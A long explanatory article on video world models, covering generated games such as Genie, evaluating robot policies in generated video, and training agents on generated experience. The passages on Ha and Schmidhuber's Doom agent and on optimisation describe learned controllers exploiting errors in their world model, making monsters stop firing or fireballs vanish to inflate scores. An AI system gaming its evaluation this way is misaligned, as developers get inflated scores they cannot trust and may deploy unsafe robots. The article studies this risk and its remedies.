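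Jack Parker-Holder, who leads the Genie research, told heise online (*Like 2021 with LLMs*) that Genie is "more of a language model than a classic video model", because it computes one frame at a time from the user's actions. Each key press goes to a cluster of TPUs, which sends back a picture. According to Google's *Ask a Techspert*, Genie doesn't use a game engine. 凤凰网 reports that Genie 4 generates frames from a rolling window and builds no lasting 3D model.

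The price list offers a weak clue to how Genie 3 works. Google bills 240 tokens per frame, close to the 220 that Cosmos 3's autoencoder would use for video of nearly the same size. But the billing unit may not match what the network processes. Without more detail from Google, outsiders can't tell why Genie 3 beat the open models in Si and colleagues' memory test, or whether its method would work for anyone else.

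### Against a game built on an engine

| | Game built on an engine | Generated game |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | Code that applies every time | Habits learned from footage, which usually apply |
| Saved progress | A file listing the state | Genie 4 cannot reopen a session that has ended |
| Several players | One shared state, drawn separately for each player | No shared state for the players' pictures to agree with |
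| Repeatability | The same inputs and random seed can reproduce a run | The noise behind every frame must also match |
| Cost of play | Mostly borne by the player's own device | A data-centre chip at work for the whole session |

Saving a game is difficult because a generated world has no stored list of facts. The nearest equivalent is the model's cache, which covers only recent frames. Genie 4 accepts reference images, so a developer could save the last frame and start a new session from it. However, a frame showing a castle gate wouldn't record that the player had already found the key.

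The same gap affects multiplayer games. If two players look down a corridor from opposite ends, a game engine draws both views from one set of positions. Two generated video streams would have to be consistent with each other in every frame about everything in the corridor, including whatever one player has just done out of the other's sight.

Repeatability matters most to the people who test games. When a tester finds a fault in an engine-built game, a programmer can replay the inputs, find the faulty line of code and change it. The developers of a generated game can also replay a run if they control the weights and the noise, but they have no line of code to change. GameNGen's phantom enemies, for example, come from a correlation spread across the network's weights, and removing them would take different footage or more training.

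Genie 4's output costs developers about $6.05 a minute, or $363 an hour, roughly five times what Decart charges for its model. A studio that sold a game for $60 would spend all of that on a player's first ten minutes. Google keeps charging after a player closes the browser tab, until the developer's program ends the session. The highest of the three paid tiers that 凤凰网 lists allows ten sessions at once, which is enough for a design team but far too few for a launch day. Prices will probably fall, since the service is new.

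### Prototypes, persistence and borrowed characters

Google promotes Genie 4 for early game prototypes and for planning film shots, according to gen-ai.news. It suits prototyping well because a designer who wants to know how a flooded city would feel from a rowing boat needs only two minutes of it, without a save file or a second player, and $12 is cheap compared with a week of an artist's time. In 2024, Valevski and colleagues hoped that people would eventually develop and edit whole games through descriptions or example images. They expected smaller steps sooner, such as turning a few frames into a new playable level. The Genie team's researchers told heise online that they think first of robotics and simulating disasters, rather than games.

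The main objection to generated worlds as games is that they lack persistence. Popular AI, a newsletter, gives the example of someone who walks through a generated castle, turns a corner and comes back to find an extra tower. It argues that a filmmaker might tolerate this but the designer of a persistent game could not. Matrix-Game 4.0 avoids much of the problem because an ordinary engine keeps track of its world. Someone has to build that world first, which gives up Genie's main attraction, but this is the more plausible way to make a game that people play for weeks.

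Generated games also raise the question of who owns the characters in them. When The Verge tried Project Genie in January, the app at first produced imitations of Nintendo's Super Mario and The Legend of Zelda, according to aggregoctt's *Google Project Genie lets you create interactive worlds*. By the end of the test, it was refusing some of those prompts, citing the "interests of third-party content providers".

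## Testing robots inside a generated world

Robot developers use generated scenes to test policies. They run a policy on camera images that a world model generates, count its successes, and use the count to decide which policies to try on a real robot. A scene that stays stable for eight seconds is too short for a game, but it is long enough for a robot to try to put a banana in a bowl.

Testing robots in the real world is slow. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a case in which 2,500 trials took 100 hours of human work. 1X (2025), which makes humanoid robots for homes, wants to compare dozens of *checkpoints*, or saved versions of a policy, from a single training run, and each checkpoint needs hundreds or thousands of trials for a reliable result. A physics engine could run the trials, but someone would have to build every scene first, whereas a world model can start from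 a photograph.

### From the first photograph to the verdict

*SC3-Eval* (Tseng, Hussein and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure for a robot arm that clears a table, putting cutlery in one bin and rubbish in another.

1. Engineers set up a real table and photograph it with the robot's three cameras. These images are the only real observations in the test.
2. The policy reads the images and the instruction and proposes a series of actions, ten for each second.
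3. The world model, a further-trained version of Cosmos 3 Nano, generates the next 24 frames for each camera.
4. The program passes the first 16 frames to the policy and discards the rest. The policy plans again from the generated images, and the loop returns to step 3.
5. The rollout ends after 20 seconds at most, and a judge decides whether the robot succeeded.

A 20-second rollout takes about 13 rounds. At 2.3 seconds a round, that is half a minute on one GPU.

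The researchers also added a check against drift. After each round, the same network works as an inverse dynamics model and infers the actions â from the generated frames. The program compares them with the l actions a that the policy commanded:

U = (1/l) · Σ ‖aᵢ − âᵢ‖

If U exceeds a threshold, the video no longer matches the commands and the program stops the rollout.

In an open-loop test, engineers replay actions recorded on the real robot. This isolates errors in the video, but the policy never has to react to a generated image. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.983 with real success rates for six policies in this easier setting. The proper test is closed-loop, with the policy reacting to the generated images, because small errors in them can change what it does next. This feedback can also help, since the policy can correct for drift in the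 images.

A person or another model then has to judge the video, because few world models let a program look up where the cup ended up. Tseng and colleagues used people, who saw real and generated videos in random order without knowing which were which. *RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o, a vision-language model, to score progress from 0 to 5. It avoided a plain yes or no because if the world model made the cup vanish halfway through, that would count as the policy's failure. Across eight policies and 4,186 rollouts, the scores had a correlation of 0.989 with the policies' results on RoboArena, a public leaderboard of trials on real robots. The evaluation took about 100 GPU-hours. This result supports using the scores to compare policies, but not to estimate how often a policy works, because they measure progress rather than success.

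Automatic judges can be badly wrong about unfamiliar movements. *WorldSimProbe* (Co, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared an automatic judge with human viewers on whether generated videos followed unusual commands. The judge marked 91.7% of the videos as following the commands, while human viewers marked 42.2%.

### Two measures of agreement

Let Rᵢ be the real success rate of policy i and Pᵢ the predicted one. The *Pearson correlation* measures how closely the points (Rᵢ, Pᵢ) lie to a rising straight line:

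r = Σ (Rᵢ − R̄)(Pᵢ − P̄) / √( Σ (Rᵢ − R̄)² · Σ (Pᵢ − P̄)² )

R̄ and P̄ are the averages over the policies. A value of 1 means a perfect line, and 0 means no linear relation.

The *mean maximum rank violation* (MMRV) measures how costly the mistakes in the ranking are. For each policy, it takes every other policy that the predictions put on the wrong side of it, finds the largest real gap among those pairs, and averages the results over all n policies:

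MMRV = (1/n) · Σᵢ maxⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| · [the predictions order i and j wrongly]

The bracket equals 1 if the order is wrong and 0 otherwise, so lower is better and 0 is perfect.

Suppose three policies succeed in 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 of real trials, and a world model predicts 0.1, 0.4 and 0.3. The real rates differ from their average by −0.3, 0 and 0.3, and the predicted rates differ from their average by −0.167, 0.133 and 0.033. The numerator of r is 0.05 + 0 + 0.01 = 0.06 and the denominator is √(0.18 × 0.0467) = 0.092, so r is about 0.65. The predictions rank only the second and third policies in the wrong order, and the real success rates of those two differ by 0.3. The first policy contributes 0 and the others contribute 0.3 each, so the MMRV is (0 + 0.3 + 0.3) / 3 = 0.2.

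The table adds two other sets of predictions for the same policies, and a third measure, the average gap between predicted and real rates.

| Predicted success | Correlation | MMRV | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10, 0.40, 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.2 | 0.23 |
| 0.70, 0.75, 0.80 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.05, 0.20, 0.35 | 1 | 0 | 0.30 |

The second and third rows score perfectly on both standard measures, because neither measure changes when all the predictions are shifted or stretched together. But in the second row, a policy that succeeds 20% of the time is predicted to succeed 70% of the time, and in the third, the best policy is predicted to fail most of the time. Correlation also doesn't show where the mistake lies. It is still fairly high in the first row, although anyone using those predictions would pick the wrong policy. MMRV detects the swap but ignores the size of the predicted gaps.

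Correlation can also be high for reasons that have little to do with the policies. Tseng and colleagues report r = 0.929 for seven policies, but they computed it from 21 points, because they scored each policy separately on choosing the right object, lifting it and placing it. Placing is much harder than choosing. Going by their published real success rates, a predictor that gave every policy the average success rate for each step would already reach about r = 0.76.

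*Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) compares its predictions with five real trials for each policy and task, a sample so small that the measured success rates are noisy. For a policy that succeeds half the time, the standard error of the measured rate is 22 percentage points.

### Gemini Robotics policies in a Veo simulator

The broadest test against real robots is Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025). The team further trained Veo 2, a text-to-video generator, on robot recordings to predict video from a starting image and a series of robot poses. The two-armed robot has four cameras, so the model generates all four views as tiles of one picture.

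The researchers tested eight versions of the VLA Gemini Robotics On-Device on five tasks, such as putting grapes in a compartment of a box. They varied the positions of the objects, the clutter and the backdrop, and reworded the instructions, added typos or translated them into another language. This gave 80 combinations of scene and instruction. Each rollout lasted eight seconds, and people marked it as a success or a failure. For comparison, they ran more than 1,600 trials on real robots over the whole study.

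In these familiar scenes, the simulator ranked the eight policies accurately. Predicted success rates rose almost linearly with real ones but were consistently lower.

The team then altered the scenes, using an image editor to change the photograph from the overhead camera and a second version of Veo 2 to generate matching views for the other three cameras. They made four kinds of change: a coloured cloth as background, a small soft toy on the table, a large soft toy, or a new object for the robot to handle. They then rebuilt the edited scenes with real props and ran five of the policies in both the generated and real versions.

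For the policy that did best in familiar scenes, the simulator predicted that the toys would do the least harm, the background more and the new object the most. The real trials agreed, with a correlation of 0.86 and an MMRV of 0.06. The correlation is based on only four kinds of change, so the order of difficulty is more useful. The predicted rates were again too low. The simulator also ranked the five policies well when the background or clutter changed. With new objects, all five did so badly that there was little difference between them.

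The videos also showed why the policies failed. When told to put a pink brush in a bowl, the policy reached for a banana, an object in its training data. A developer could respond by collecting more recordings with unfamiliar objects.

In the last part of the study, the team searched for unsafe behaviour, which is hard to do with real people and knives. They generated scenes containing a hazard and used Gemini 2.5 Pro to keep only those where recognising the danger required both the image and the request, and where either the request was ambiguous or a person was within reach. They left out requests that are plainly dangerous in themselves, such as pouring bleach on an electronic device, because a separate filter can refuse those without a rollout.

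In one case the search found, the policy was told "Quick, grab the red block!" and moved the gripper to the block, touching a human hand beside it. In another, it was told to close a laptop and did so although a pair of scissors was lying on it. The robot did the same things when the team set up both scenes with real props, which is good evidence that the method finds real faults. A search that finds nothing doesn't show that a policy is safe, however, because Google DeepMind gives examples but not the share of real hazards that the simulator misses. Some of its videos also contain plain errors. In one, a new object appears from nowhere while the gripper is handling something else.

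### 1X and the value of failures

The 1X World Model generates four seconds of video from the robot's actions and also estimates how likely the attempt is to succeed, so it needs no separate judge. 1X trained it to make this estimate using recorded attempts labelled as successes or failures. The company then tested the model on attempts held back from training, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. On a task of moving objects between shelves, the model predicted the outcome correctly 63% of the time, and 71% after 1X added recordings of a different task to the training data.

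That sounds too inaccurate to be useful, but 1X calculates that a model with 70% accuracy can pick the better of two policies 90% of the time if their real success rates are 15 points apart. The arithmetic depends on the number of rollouts. If the model is wrong in 30% of cases, equally often in both directions, a policy with real success rate p gets a predicted rate of

0.7 · p + 0.3 · (1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.4 · p

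Two policies with real success rates of 45% and 60% would score 48% and 54% in the generated world. Because the gap shrinks from 15 points to 6, ranking them correctly 90% of the time takes about 230 generated rollouts of each policy, compared with about 37 real trials. Generated rollouts are cheap enough to make this worthwhile. A policy that never succeeds in reality would still score 30%, so the absolute scores are useless without correction.

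This calculation assumes that the model's errors affect both policies equally. More rollouts average out random errors but don't remove a systematic bias toward one kind of policy. 1X found one such bias in a model trained on data that contained no failures. The model made tasks too easy by shifting objects into better positions for the gripper and letting the hand grasp things from too far away. Failures that people staged by remote control were too obvious to help much. The useful examples came from policies failing on their own.

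With little data about an air fryer, the model also treated the tray and the body as one piece, so the whole appliance came off the counter. More recordings fixed that, but the model still handled unfamiliar objects badly, and its errors grew with each step when the robot walked.

In the company's experiments, a checkpoint with a clearly higher predicted score usually also did better on the real robot, although the margins differed. The real-robot score included a penalty for human intervention and a bonus for frequent attempts, so it was not a success rate and could not be used to confirm the predicted percentages.

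### Successes that would not happen

*MiraBench* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a Peking University study of models built by other groups, tested this optimism. The researchers altered recordings of successful actions so that the task should fail, for example through too weak a grip, an early release or a hand that overshoots. A faithful model should then show the object falling or staying put.

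When actions were altered so that they should fail, the smaller DreamDojo model showed a failure in 48.7% of cases. After further training on recordings from one humanoid, nearly all of them successes, that fell to 23.1%, while the share of ordinary tasks that the model showed correctly rose from 14% to 92%. Developers who check only ordinary tasks would therefore see an improvement and miss that the model had become worse at showing failures, which a test needs it to do. The larger model showed failures in 12.8% of cases with or without the extra training. The researchers inferred from basic physics that the altered actions would fail and did not run them on a robot, so a few might have succeeded.

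Co and colleagues used a physics engine to confirm that the gripper never took hold of the object. In the hardest cases, the scene looked as if a grasp was under way, but the command that would produce it was missing. Across six world models, the object correctly stayed still an average of only 38.6% of the time. In a block-stacking test, the researchers increasingly disturbed the robot's actions until the task failed. One model kept showing success until the disturbance was 7 times as large as the one that caused failure in the physics engine, and another until it was 36 times as large.

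Errors of this kind inflate the scores of weak policies most, because weak policies miss more grasps. *GroundedDream* (2026) finds that Ctrl-World and a second model overrate weak checkpoints more than strong ones, which narrows the gap between their scores. In *DreamTrue* (2026), a line fitted to one ordinary world model's predictions implies a score of about 9% for a policy that never succeeds.

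Other models underestimate success rates. *PrimeSim* (2026) compared a version of Wan2.2 with a physics simulator on eight policies and found a correlation of 0.91. But for the three best policies, which had success rates of 79%, 82% and 85% in the simulator, the model predicted 67%, 69.3% and 66.7%, ranking the best policy last of the three. The paper's new model had a correlation of 0.99 and an average gap of 2.8 points. Because some models overestimate success rates and others underestimate them, no standard correction exists.

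A small average gap between real and generated success rates can hide poor predictions of individual episodes. *Skeleton-Grounded Latent Action Model for Robot World Models* (2026) reports an average gap of only 4.8 points over seven policies and 105 episodes. Its published percentages imply that 9 episodes succeeded in reality and 10 in the generated videos, but only 3 succeeded in both.

*WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives the most negative assessment of world models as test environments. The team ran five policies on 20 two-armed tasks in a physics simulator and in seven world models. They correlated each world model's results with the simulator's separately for each task before averaging, so a world model could not score well just by reproducing which tasks are hard. The best world model reached 0.60 and the other six ranged from −0.31 to 0.26, whereas a second run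 of the simulator reached 0.94.

They also looked for small changes to a scene that sharply reduced a policy's success. In one case, a policy picked up a bottle every time when the bottle was turned by 60 degrees and never when it was turned by 80. Four of the models predicted that success would rise, one predicted no change, and two predicted a fall of 20 points. Across 60 such pairs of scenes, 95.2% of the models' predictions understated the change. A developer relying on them would overestimate how robust a policy is.

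### When a ranking is enough

A world model's ranking of policies is enough if real trials follow and a mistake wastes only time. A team with 40 checkpoints can run all of them in a world model, test the best five on the robot and lose little if the true best was sixth. The ranking is most reliable when the policies differ widely in performance and the tasks are in the world model's training data. It is less reliable when the policies perform almost equally or when a shortcut speeds up generation. In *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026), some models reversed the real order of two well-known policies when they generated video in only two denoising steps.

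Deciding whether to put a robot in someone's kitchen requires knowing its absolute failure rate. Developers of dangerous machines usually write a *safety case*, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In it, they have to state how often the robot will fail and under what conditions. Showing with 95% confidence that a policy fails in fewer than 1% of cases takes about 300 real trials in a row without a failure. Generated trials cannot replace these if the model's own error is larger than the failure rate being tested, and even the 2.8-point error in *PrimeSim* is nearly three times the 1% threshold.

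Real and generated trials can be combined. Engineers run n scenes both on the robot and in the world model, run many more in the model alone, and correct the model's average by the difference they found:

R̂ = P̄ + (1/n) · Σ (yⱼ − pⱼ)

P̄ is the model's average over all its rollouts, and yⱼ and pⱼ are the real and predicted outcomes in paired scene j, with 1 for success and 0 for failure. The correction removes a constant bias, but its precision depends on how often the model and the real trials agree on individual scenes. For a policy that succeeds half the time, one real trial has a variance of 0.25. If the model gets 30% of outcomes wrong, with false successes and false failures equally common, the difference yⱼ − pⱼ has a variance of 0.3, which is worse than using the real trials alone. If it gets 10% wrong, the variance is 0.1, and engineers need only 40% as many real trials for the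 same precision. An accuracy of 70% is therefore enough for 1X to choose between checkpoints but doesn't help estimate how often one of them fails.

The correction also holds only for scenes like the paired ones, but the accidents that matter to a safety case are rare and seldom resemble the training data. For such accidents, generated scenes are best used to find hazards that engineers then reproduce with props, as Google DeepMind did.

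## Training robots and agents on generated experience

World models can generate experience for training policies as well as testing them. Developers have a video model generate demonstrations for a policy to imitate, let a policy practise by trial and error inside the world model, or rebuild a real task as a simulation and train the policy there. Each method gets its physics from a different source, so each passes different errors on to the robot.

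### Demonstrations from a video model

Jang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *DreamGen*, produced robot demonstrations in four steps.

1. They took an open video generator, usually Wan2.1, and trained it further on recordings of people steering the target robot by remote control.
2. They gave the generator a photograph of a scene and an instruction, such as to pour water, and it produced a video of the robot doing so.
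3. An inverse dynamics model, trained on the same recordings, estimated the robot's commands between frames of the generated video.
4. They trained a policy on the videos and the estimated commands, as if a person had recorded both.

The method was first used to add generated recordings to a small set of real ones. The nine tasks included folding towels, wiping up liquid and scooping sweets, which are hard to simulate in a physics engine. The policies trained on 10 to 13 real recordings of each task, or 25 for folding, and 40 to 300 generated ones.

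| Robot | Tasks | Success with real recordings only | Success with generated recordings added |
|---|---|---|---|
| GR1 humanoid | 4 | 37% | 46.4% |
| Franka arm | 3 | 23% | 37% |
| SO-100, a low-cost arm | 2 | 21% | 45.5% |

The policies trained without generated data used only a tenth to a quarter of the recordings the team had collected. Almost any kind of extra data helps most when there are so few recordings.

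For the second use, the researchers trained the generator on 2,884 recordings of the humanoid picking things up and putting them down in one laboratory. It could then produce videos of the robot ironing a shirt or using a vacuum cleaner. A policy trained only on 50 such videos for each of 14 new behaviours succeeded 43.2% of the time on average, against 11.2% for one trained on the pick-and-place recordings. Results ranged from 95% for watering flowers to 10% for closing a lunchbox. Scores on some tasks included partial credit, such as half a point for lifting a bottle without pouring. In places where nobody had recorded the robot, success over 13 tasks rose from 0% to 28.5%.

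This method doesn't check whether the estimated commands would produce the result shown. If a generated video shows a cup rising when the robot's fingers never closed on it, the inverse dynamics model still labels the movement, and the policy learns a grasp that fails. Because the policy just imitates the data, it picks up such errors only about as often as they occur.

The method also uses a lot of computing. For a simulated kitchen benchmark, the team generated 240,000 recordings in 54 hours on 1,500 GPUs, or about 20 GPU-minutes per recording. Success rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of recordings, so each gain of the same size requires several times as many new recordings as the last.

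### Motion from video, contact from a physics engine

GRAIL, a system from NVIDIA and UCLA, takes only motion from the video model and uses a physics engine to simulate contact. Its paper was one of six finalists for the best paper award at November's Conference on Robot Learning, according to *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026).

*GRAIL* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts with a simulator-ready 3D scene containing an object, a camera and a human figure with the proportions of the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot. A commercial video generator takes the rendered first frame and animates the figure picking up the object. The figure is human because video generators have learned more about human hands than robot hands, and because tracking software works better on people than on robots.

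Other software then recovers the 3D motion of the body and the object from the video. Video alone leaves scale and depth ambiguous, but the researchers specified the object's shape, the camera's position and the depth of the room, so the software already has them. It then transfers the motion to the robot's joints.

The recovered motion is only a reference. A policy learns to follow it by reinforcement learning in a physics simulator, with further rewards for moving the object correctly and keeping the fingers on it. If the video showed an impossible grasp, the simulated hand would drop the object and the policy would lose reward. Another policy then learns to do the same from the robot's head camera, with varied lighting and surfaces during training.

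In one test, a simulated figure had to reproduce generated motions involving 20 everyday objects. It stayed close to GRAIL's motions in 88.9% of frames, and to those from the best of three earlier methods in 24.0%. The full system produced more than 20,000 sequences. A real G1 using visual policies trained only on this data picked up objects from its training set in 84% of attempts and new objects in 80%. Each set had five objects, with ten attempts at each. The G1 climbed stairs in 90% of attempts.

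With 50 attempts, the true rate could easily be ten points higher or lower. The result shows that the method can work without robot recordings of the task, but the team did not compare these policies with ones trained on real demonstrations. The robot's hands could only open or close, which rules out finer finger work.

### A learned game and its loopholes

In *World Models* (2018), which shares its title with a 2026 survey, Ha and Schmidhuber showed what can go wrong when an agent practises inside a model. They trained one to play a level of Doom without running the game during training. The player has to dodge fireballs, and the score is the number of time steps survived, up to 2,100.

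"World Models" (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) trained a network on 10,000 recorded games of random play to predict the latent vector of the next frame and whether the player would die. The paper then evolved a controller with only 1,088 parameters to survive as long as possible in the predicted game.

The early controllers did well in the network's simulation of Doom by exploiting its errors. One moved so that the monsters never fired, and another made fireballs vanish as they formed, though neither trick works in the real game. The controllers could search for such tricks efficiently because they had access to the network's internal memory, as if a player could see inside the game engine.

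Ha and Schmidhuber responded by adding randomness. Their network assigns probabilities to several possible next latents, and a setting called the *temperature* controls how widely the program samples from them. At a low temperature, the monsters never fired. At a higher one, the fireballs became erratic, and tricks stopped working reliably.

| Temperature | Average score in the learned game | Average score in Doom |
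|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

At the lowest temperature, the agent was almost perfect in the learned game but slightly worse in Doom than random play, which scores 210. Raising the temperature fixed this by making the learned game more random, and agents did best in Doom at a temperature of 1.15. Ha and Schmidhuber could find that setting only by running each agent 100 times in the real game, because the score in the learned game falls steadily as the temperature rises. A robot developer who tunes a model this way needs to test each agent on the real robot.

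### Why optimisation finds the model's mistakes

Let J(π) be the real success rate of a policy π and Ĵ(π) the rate that the world model predicts. The difference is the model's error for that policy:

Ĵ(π) = J(π) + e(π)

Suppose 100 policies each succeed half the time on the robot, and the world model's predictions of their success rates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The highest prediction will be about 75% on average, or about 82% with 1,000 policies, but the policy with the highest prediction will still succeed only half the time on the robot.

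Reinforcement learning makes this worse, because it searches step by step in the direction that raises the prediction:

∇Ĵ = ∇J + ∇e

Each update can therefore increase the error as easily as the policy's skill. It may also lead the policy into situations absent from the model's training data, where errors tend to be larger.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that this danger is general, at least for environments with finitely many states and actions. In the paper, a model is exploitable if it predicts a higher value for one policy than for another when the real values are in the opposite order. This happens whenever a small change to a policy raises its predicted value and lowers its real value. Such a change exists unless the predicted and real slopes point the same way at every policy, in which case the model ranks all policies in their real order. Any other model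 that predicts different values for different policies is exploitable, even if developers consider only policies close to the best.

The size of the reversal matters more in practice. Let each step give a reward between 0 and 1, and let H be the effective number of steps that count towards the total. Let δ be the largest error in the model's transition probabilities. Solving the paper's bound for the largest possible reversal ε gives

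ε = H · (H − 1) / (H − 1 + 1/δ)

With δ = 0.01, the reversal can reach 0.83 out of a possible 10 over ten steps, and 49.7 out of a possible 100 over a hundred steps. A one-per-cent error that misleads a developer slightly in a short task can therefore mislead them badly in a long one. These are worst cases, and typical reversals should be smaller, but they are a good reason to keep practice rollouts short.

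### Dreamer 4 and SIMA 2

The Dreamer series of agents learns mainly by practising inside a world model. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) introduced *Dreamer 3*, the first agent to collect diamonds in Minecraft without human recordings or a hand-built curriculum. But it also played the real game for 100 million steps, or almost two months at normal speed, and a half-trained robot practising that long in the physical world could do a lot of damage.

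*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes Dreamer 4, an agent that learned Minecraft without live play, from a fixed set of 2,541 hours of human recordings. The researchers first trained a world model on the recordings, then taught the same network to imitate the players and predict rewards. Finally, they froze most of the network and improved the policy by reinforcement learning on rollouts generated by the world model.

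Several choices in the design limit exploitation:

- Each rollout starts from a moment in the recordings.
- The policy pays a penalty for straying from a frozen copy of the imitation policy, which keeps it close to what players did and so to situations that the model has data on.
- Each update depends only on whether an imagined result was better or worse than expected, and not by how much, so one absurdly good prediction cannot dominate.
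- The task does not feed into the predictions. Otherwise the model could learn that diamonds tend to appear when the task is to find them.
- The world model learns its predictions from ordinary clips and not from clips selected for success.

The agent played 1,000 hour-long games of real Minecraft. It made a stone pickaxe in over 90% of them, made an iron pickaxe in 29% and found a diamond, which takes an experienced player about 24,000 actions, in 0.7%. A vision-language-action (VLA) model trained on the same recordings made an iron pickaxe in 11%. OpenAI's earlier VPT agent, which learned from about 100 times as much video, seldom got beyond making sticks. Imagined practice helped most on the hardest items, and because the final score came from the real game, the gain was not an artefact of the world model. Still, the success rate for diamonds is far too low for a robot.

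*SIMA 2* (2025) describes a Google DeepMind agent, based on Gemini, that plays with a keyboard and mouse. It learned in ordinary video games but could also find its way to landmarks in photorealistic worlds generated by Genie 3. In those worlds, one Gemini model then set tasks that looked achievable, the agent attempted them, and another Gemini model scored a video of each attempt from 0 to 100. The agent improved by training on these scored attempts.

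Scores often rose by 25 points or more on the training tasks in Genie 3, and the agent also improved in most of the held-out generated worlds. This is weaker evidence than Dreamer 4's, because the world and the judge were both learned models, with no check in a real environment. The same loop did work in ASKA, a conventional game new to the agent, where the agent passed the success threshold of 50 across a fixed set of tasks. None of these tests involved a robot, and finding a landmark depends little on physical contact.

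### Practice for a real robot arm

Sharma, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *World-Gymnast*, tested whether practice in a video model helps a physical robot. They started with a VLA that had learned from demonstrations on the WidowX, a small robot arm. For each task the policy made eight attempts from the same photograph inside the video model, each up to 40 steps long, and GPT-4o marked every attempt as a success (r = 1) or a failure (r = 0). The update weighted each attempt k by

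A_k = (r_k − μ) / σ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the eight marks. If two attempts succeed, each gets a weight of +1.62 and the six failures get −0.54, so the policy becomes more likely to repeat what worked. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, the program discards the group because it contains nothing to compare.

The researchers then ran 50 trials of each task on the real arm. They compared four policies: the original one, one trained further on generated successes, one trained by reinforcement learning in a conventional simulator, and one trained by reinforcement learning in the video model.

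| Task | Original policy | Imitating generated successes | Practice in a conventional simulator | Practice in the video model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the drawer | 40% | 30% | 34% | 58% |
| Close the drawer | 62% | 60% | 74% | 62% |
| Put the aubergine in the sink | 4% | 10% | 32% | 72% |
| Put the aubergine in the basket | 8% | 17% | 40% | 78% |
| Average | 28.5% | 29% | 45% | 67.5% |

The second column is the closest to a direct comparison with generated demonstrations. The researchers ran the policy in the same video model for the same number of steps and kept the attempts that the judge marked as successes. Training on these hardly helped. Unlike DreamGen's videos of new behaviours, these attempts showed only what the policy could already do. Reinforcement learning also uses the failures.

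The comparison with the conventional simulator is harder to interpret. Training there used partial rewards because the policy almost never completed a task, so the gap reflects differences in both the environment and the reward scheme. On the other hand, that simulator contained copies of the test scenes, which the training tasks in the video model did not include.

Later results on hardware also show gains, though some are smaller. *Physical Canvas* (2026) used a model that predicts touch as well as images. Training in it raised the success rate of π0.5, a widely used VLA, from 59.1% to 67.5% over four tasks. A weaker policy improved from 11.2% to 16.6% but stayed at zero on two of the tasks, probably because the learning rule had no successes to reinforce. In *Achieve What You Imagined* (2026), reinforcement learning with feedback from a world model raised success from 43.4% to 75.1% over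 four tasks, 13.7 points above the strongest rival policy, π0.5.

### Remedies for exploited errors

The most direct remedy is to train the world model on the policy's own real attempts. *VLAW* (2026) includes failed attempts, because models trained mostly on successes predict success too often. *World-VLA-Loop* (2026) finds that one round of this training is not enough, because an improved policy makes new kinds of mistakes that the world model has no data on. It therefore alternates between retraining the world model and the policy, focusing on attempts that almost succeed.

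Sharma and colleagues tried this with about 100 real attempts at each task. After more practice in the updated model, the policy closed the drawer in 95% of trials, up from 62%. They report this result for only one task. Jang and colleagues also recorded 100 attempts for each task on their humanoid, so this approach loses much of the saving in real data. Practising from a single photograph of the test scene brought success on the drawer to 100% but made the policy worse at most other tasks.

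Shorter rollouts take less computation. WoVR, a system for training vision-language-action models, shortens them by starting from selected frames in recordings, so that fewer errors build up, according to *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026). WoVR also keeps the first frame in the world model's context to stabilise the rollouts, according to *WoVR+* (2026), which extends the system to robots with several cameras and to longer tasks. *HaWMPO* (2026) adds a separate model to the training loop to reduce the influence of hallucinated rollouts on the policy.

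A more accurate world model also helps, but only modestly. When *Physical Canvas* trained its model further for consistency, π0.5's average success on the robot rose by another 3.3 points, though success at one task fell from 90.0% to 86.6%.

All of these lower the risk without removing it. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* points out that confirming the model has enough data near a rollout does not establish a gain in the real world. All the robot gains reported in this section were measured in trials on hardware. A developer who skipped those trials could miss a failure like that of Ha and Schmidhuber's agent at the lowest temperature, which scored well in its model but poorly in the actual game.

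### Rebuilding a real task as a simulation

World Labs starts from the physical task, using a method it calls "real-to-sim-to-real". Its system came from SceniX, a robotics simulation company that joined World Labs in July 2026.

Engineers record the robot, its sensors, the surroundings, the objects and some demonstrations of the task. Software turns these recordings into an interactive simulation, using different techniques for rigid objects, such as boxes, and flexible ones, such as cables. The engineers check the simulation by running the same sequence of actions in it and on the robot, then comparing the camera images and the objects' movements. They then vary the lighting, clutter, object positions, physical properties and camera angles, and train a policy on the variations. They generate more training scenarios for the situations where the policy fails.

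World Labs reports that the resulting policies worked on real robots with no real training data. Five ran for an hour without human help:

- an RB-Y1 robot routing a power cord around a refrigerator
- a YAM arm plugging and unplugging cables
- a Flexiv arm moving test tubes
- an xArm picking single markers out of clutter
- an xArm doing the same with pencils

A two-armed ALOHA robot also packed boxes, including under changed lighting.

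"Zero real-world training data" describes only the policy's training. The system still needs real recordings, including demonstrations, to build the simulation. World Labs also presents transfer across varied robots and tasks as a first. In March 2026, Ai2, a non-profit research institute, had already announced robot models that moved from simulation to real robots without further training.

World Labs doesn't report success rates for the trained tasks, the number of attempts or a comparison with a policy trained on real demonstrations. If a robot makes one attempt a minute, an hour without failure is 60 successes in a row, which is still compatible with a failure rate of nearly 5%. World Labs also doesn't report how long each reconstruction takes, so it is unclear whether reconstruction is faster than collecting demonstrations.

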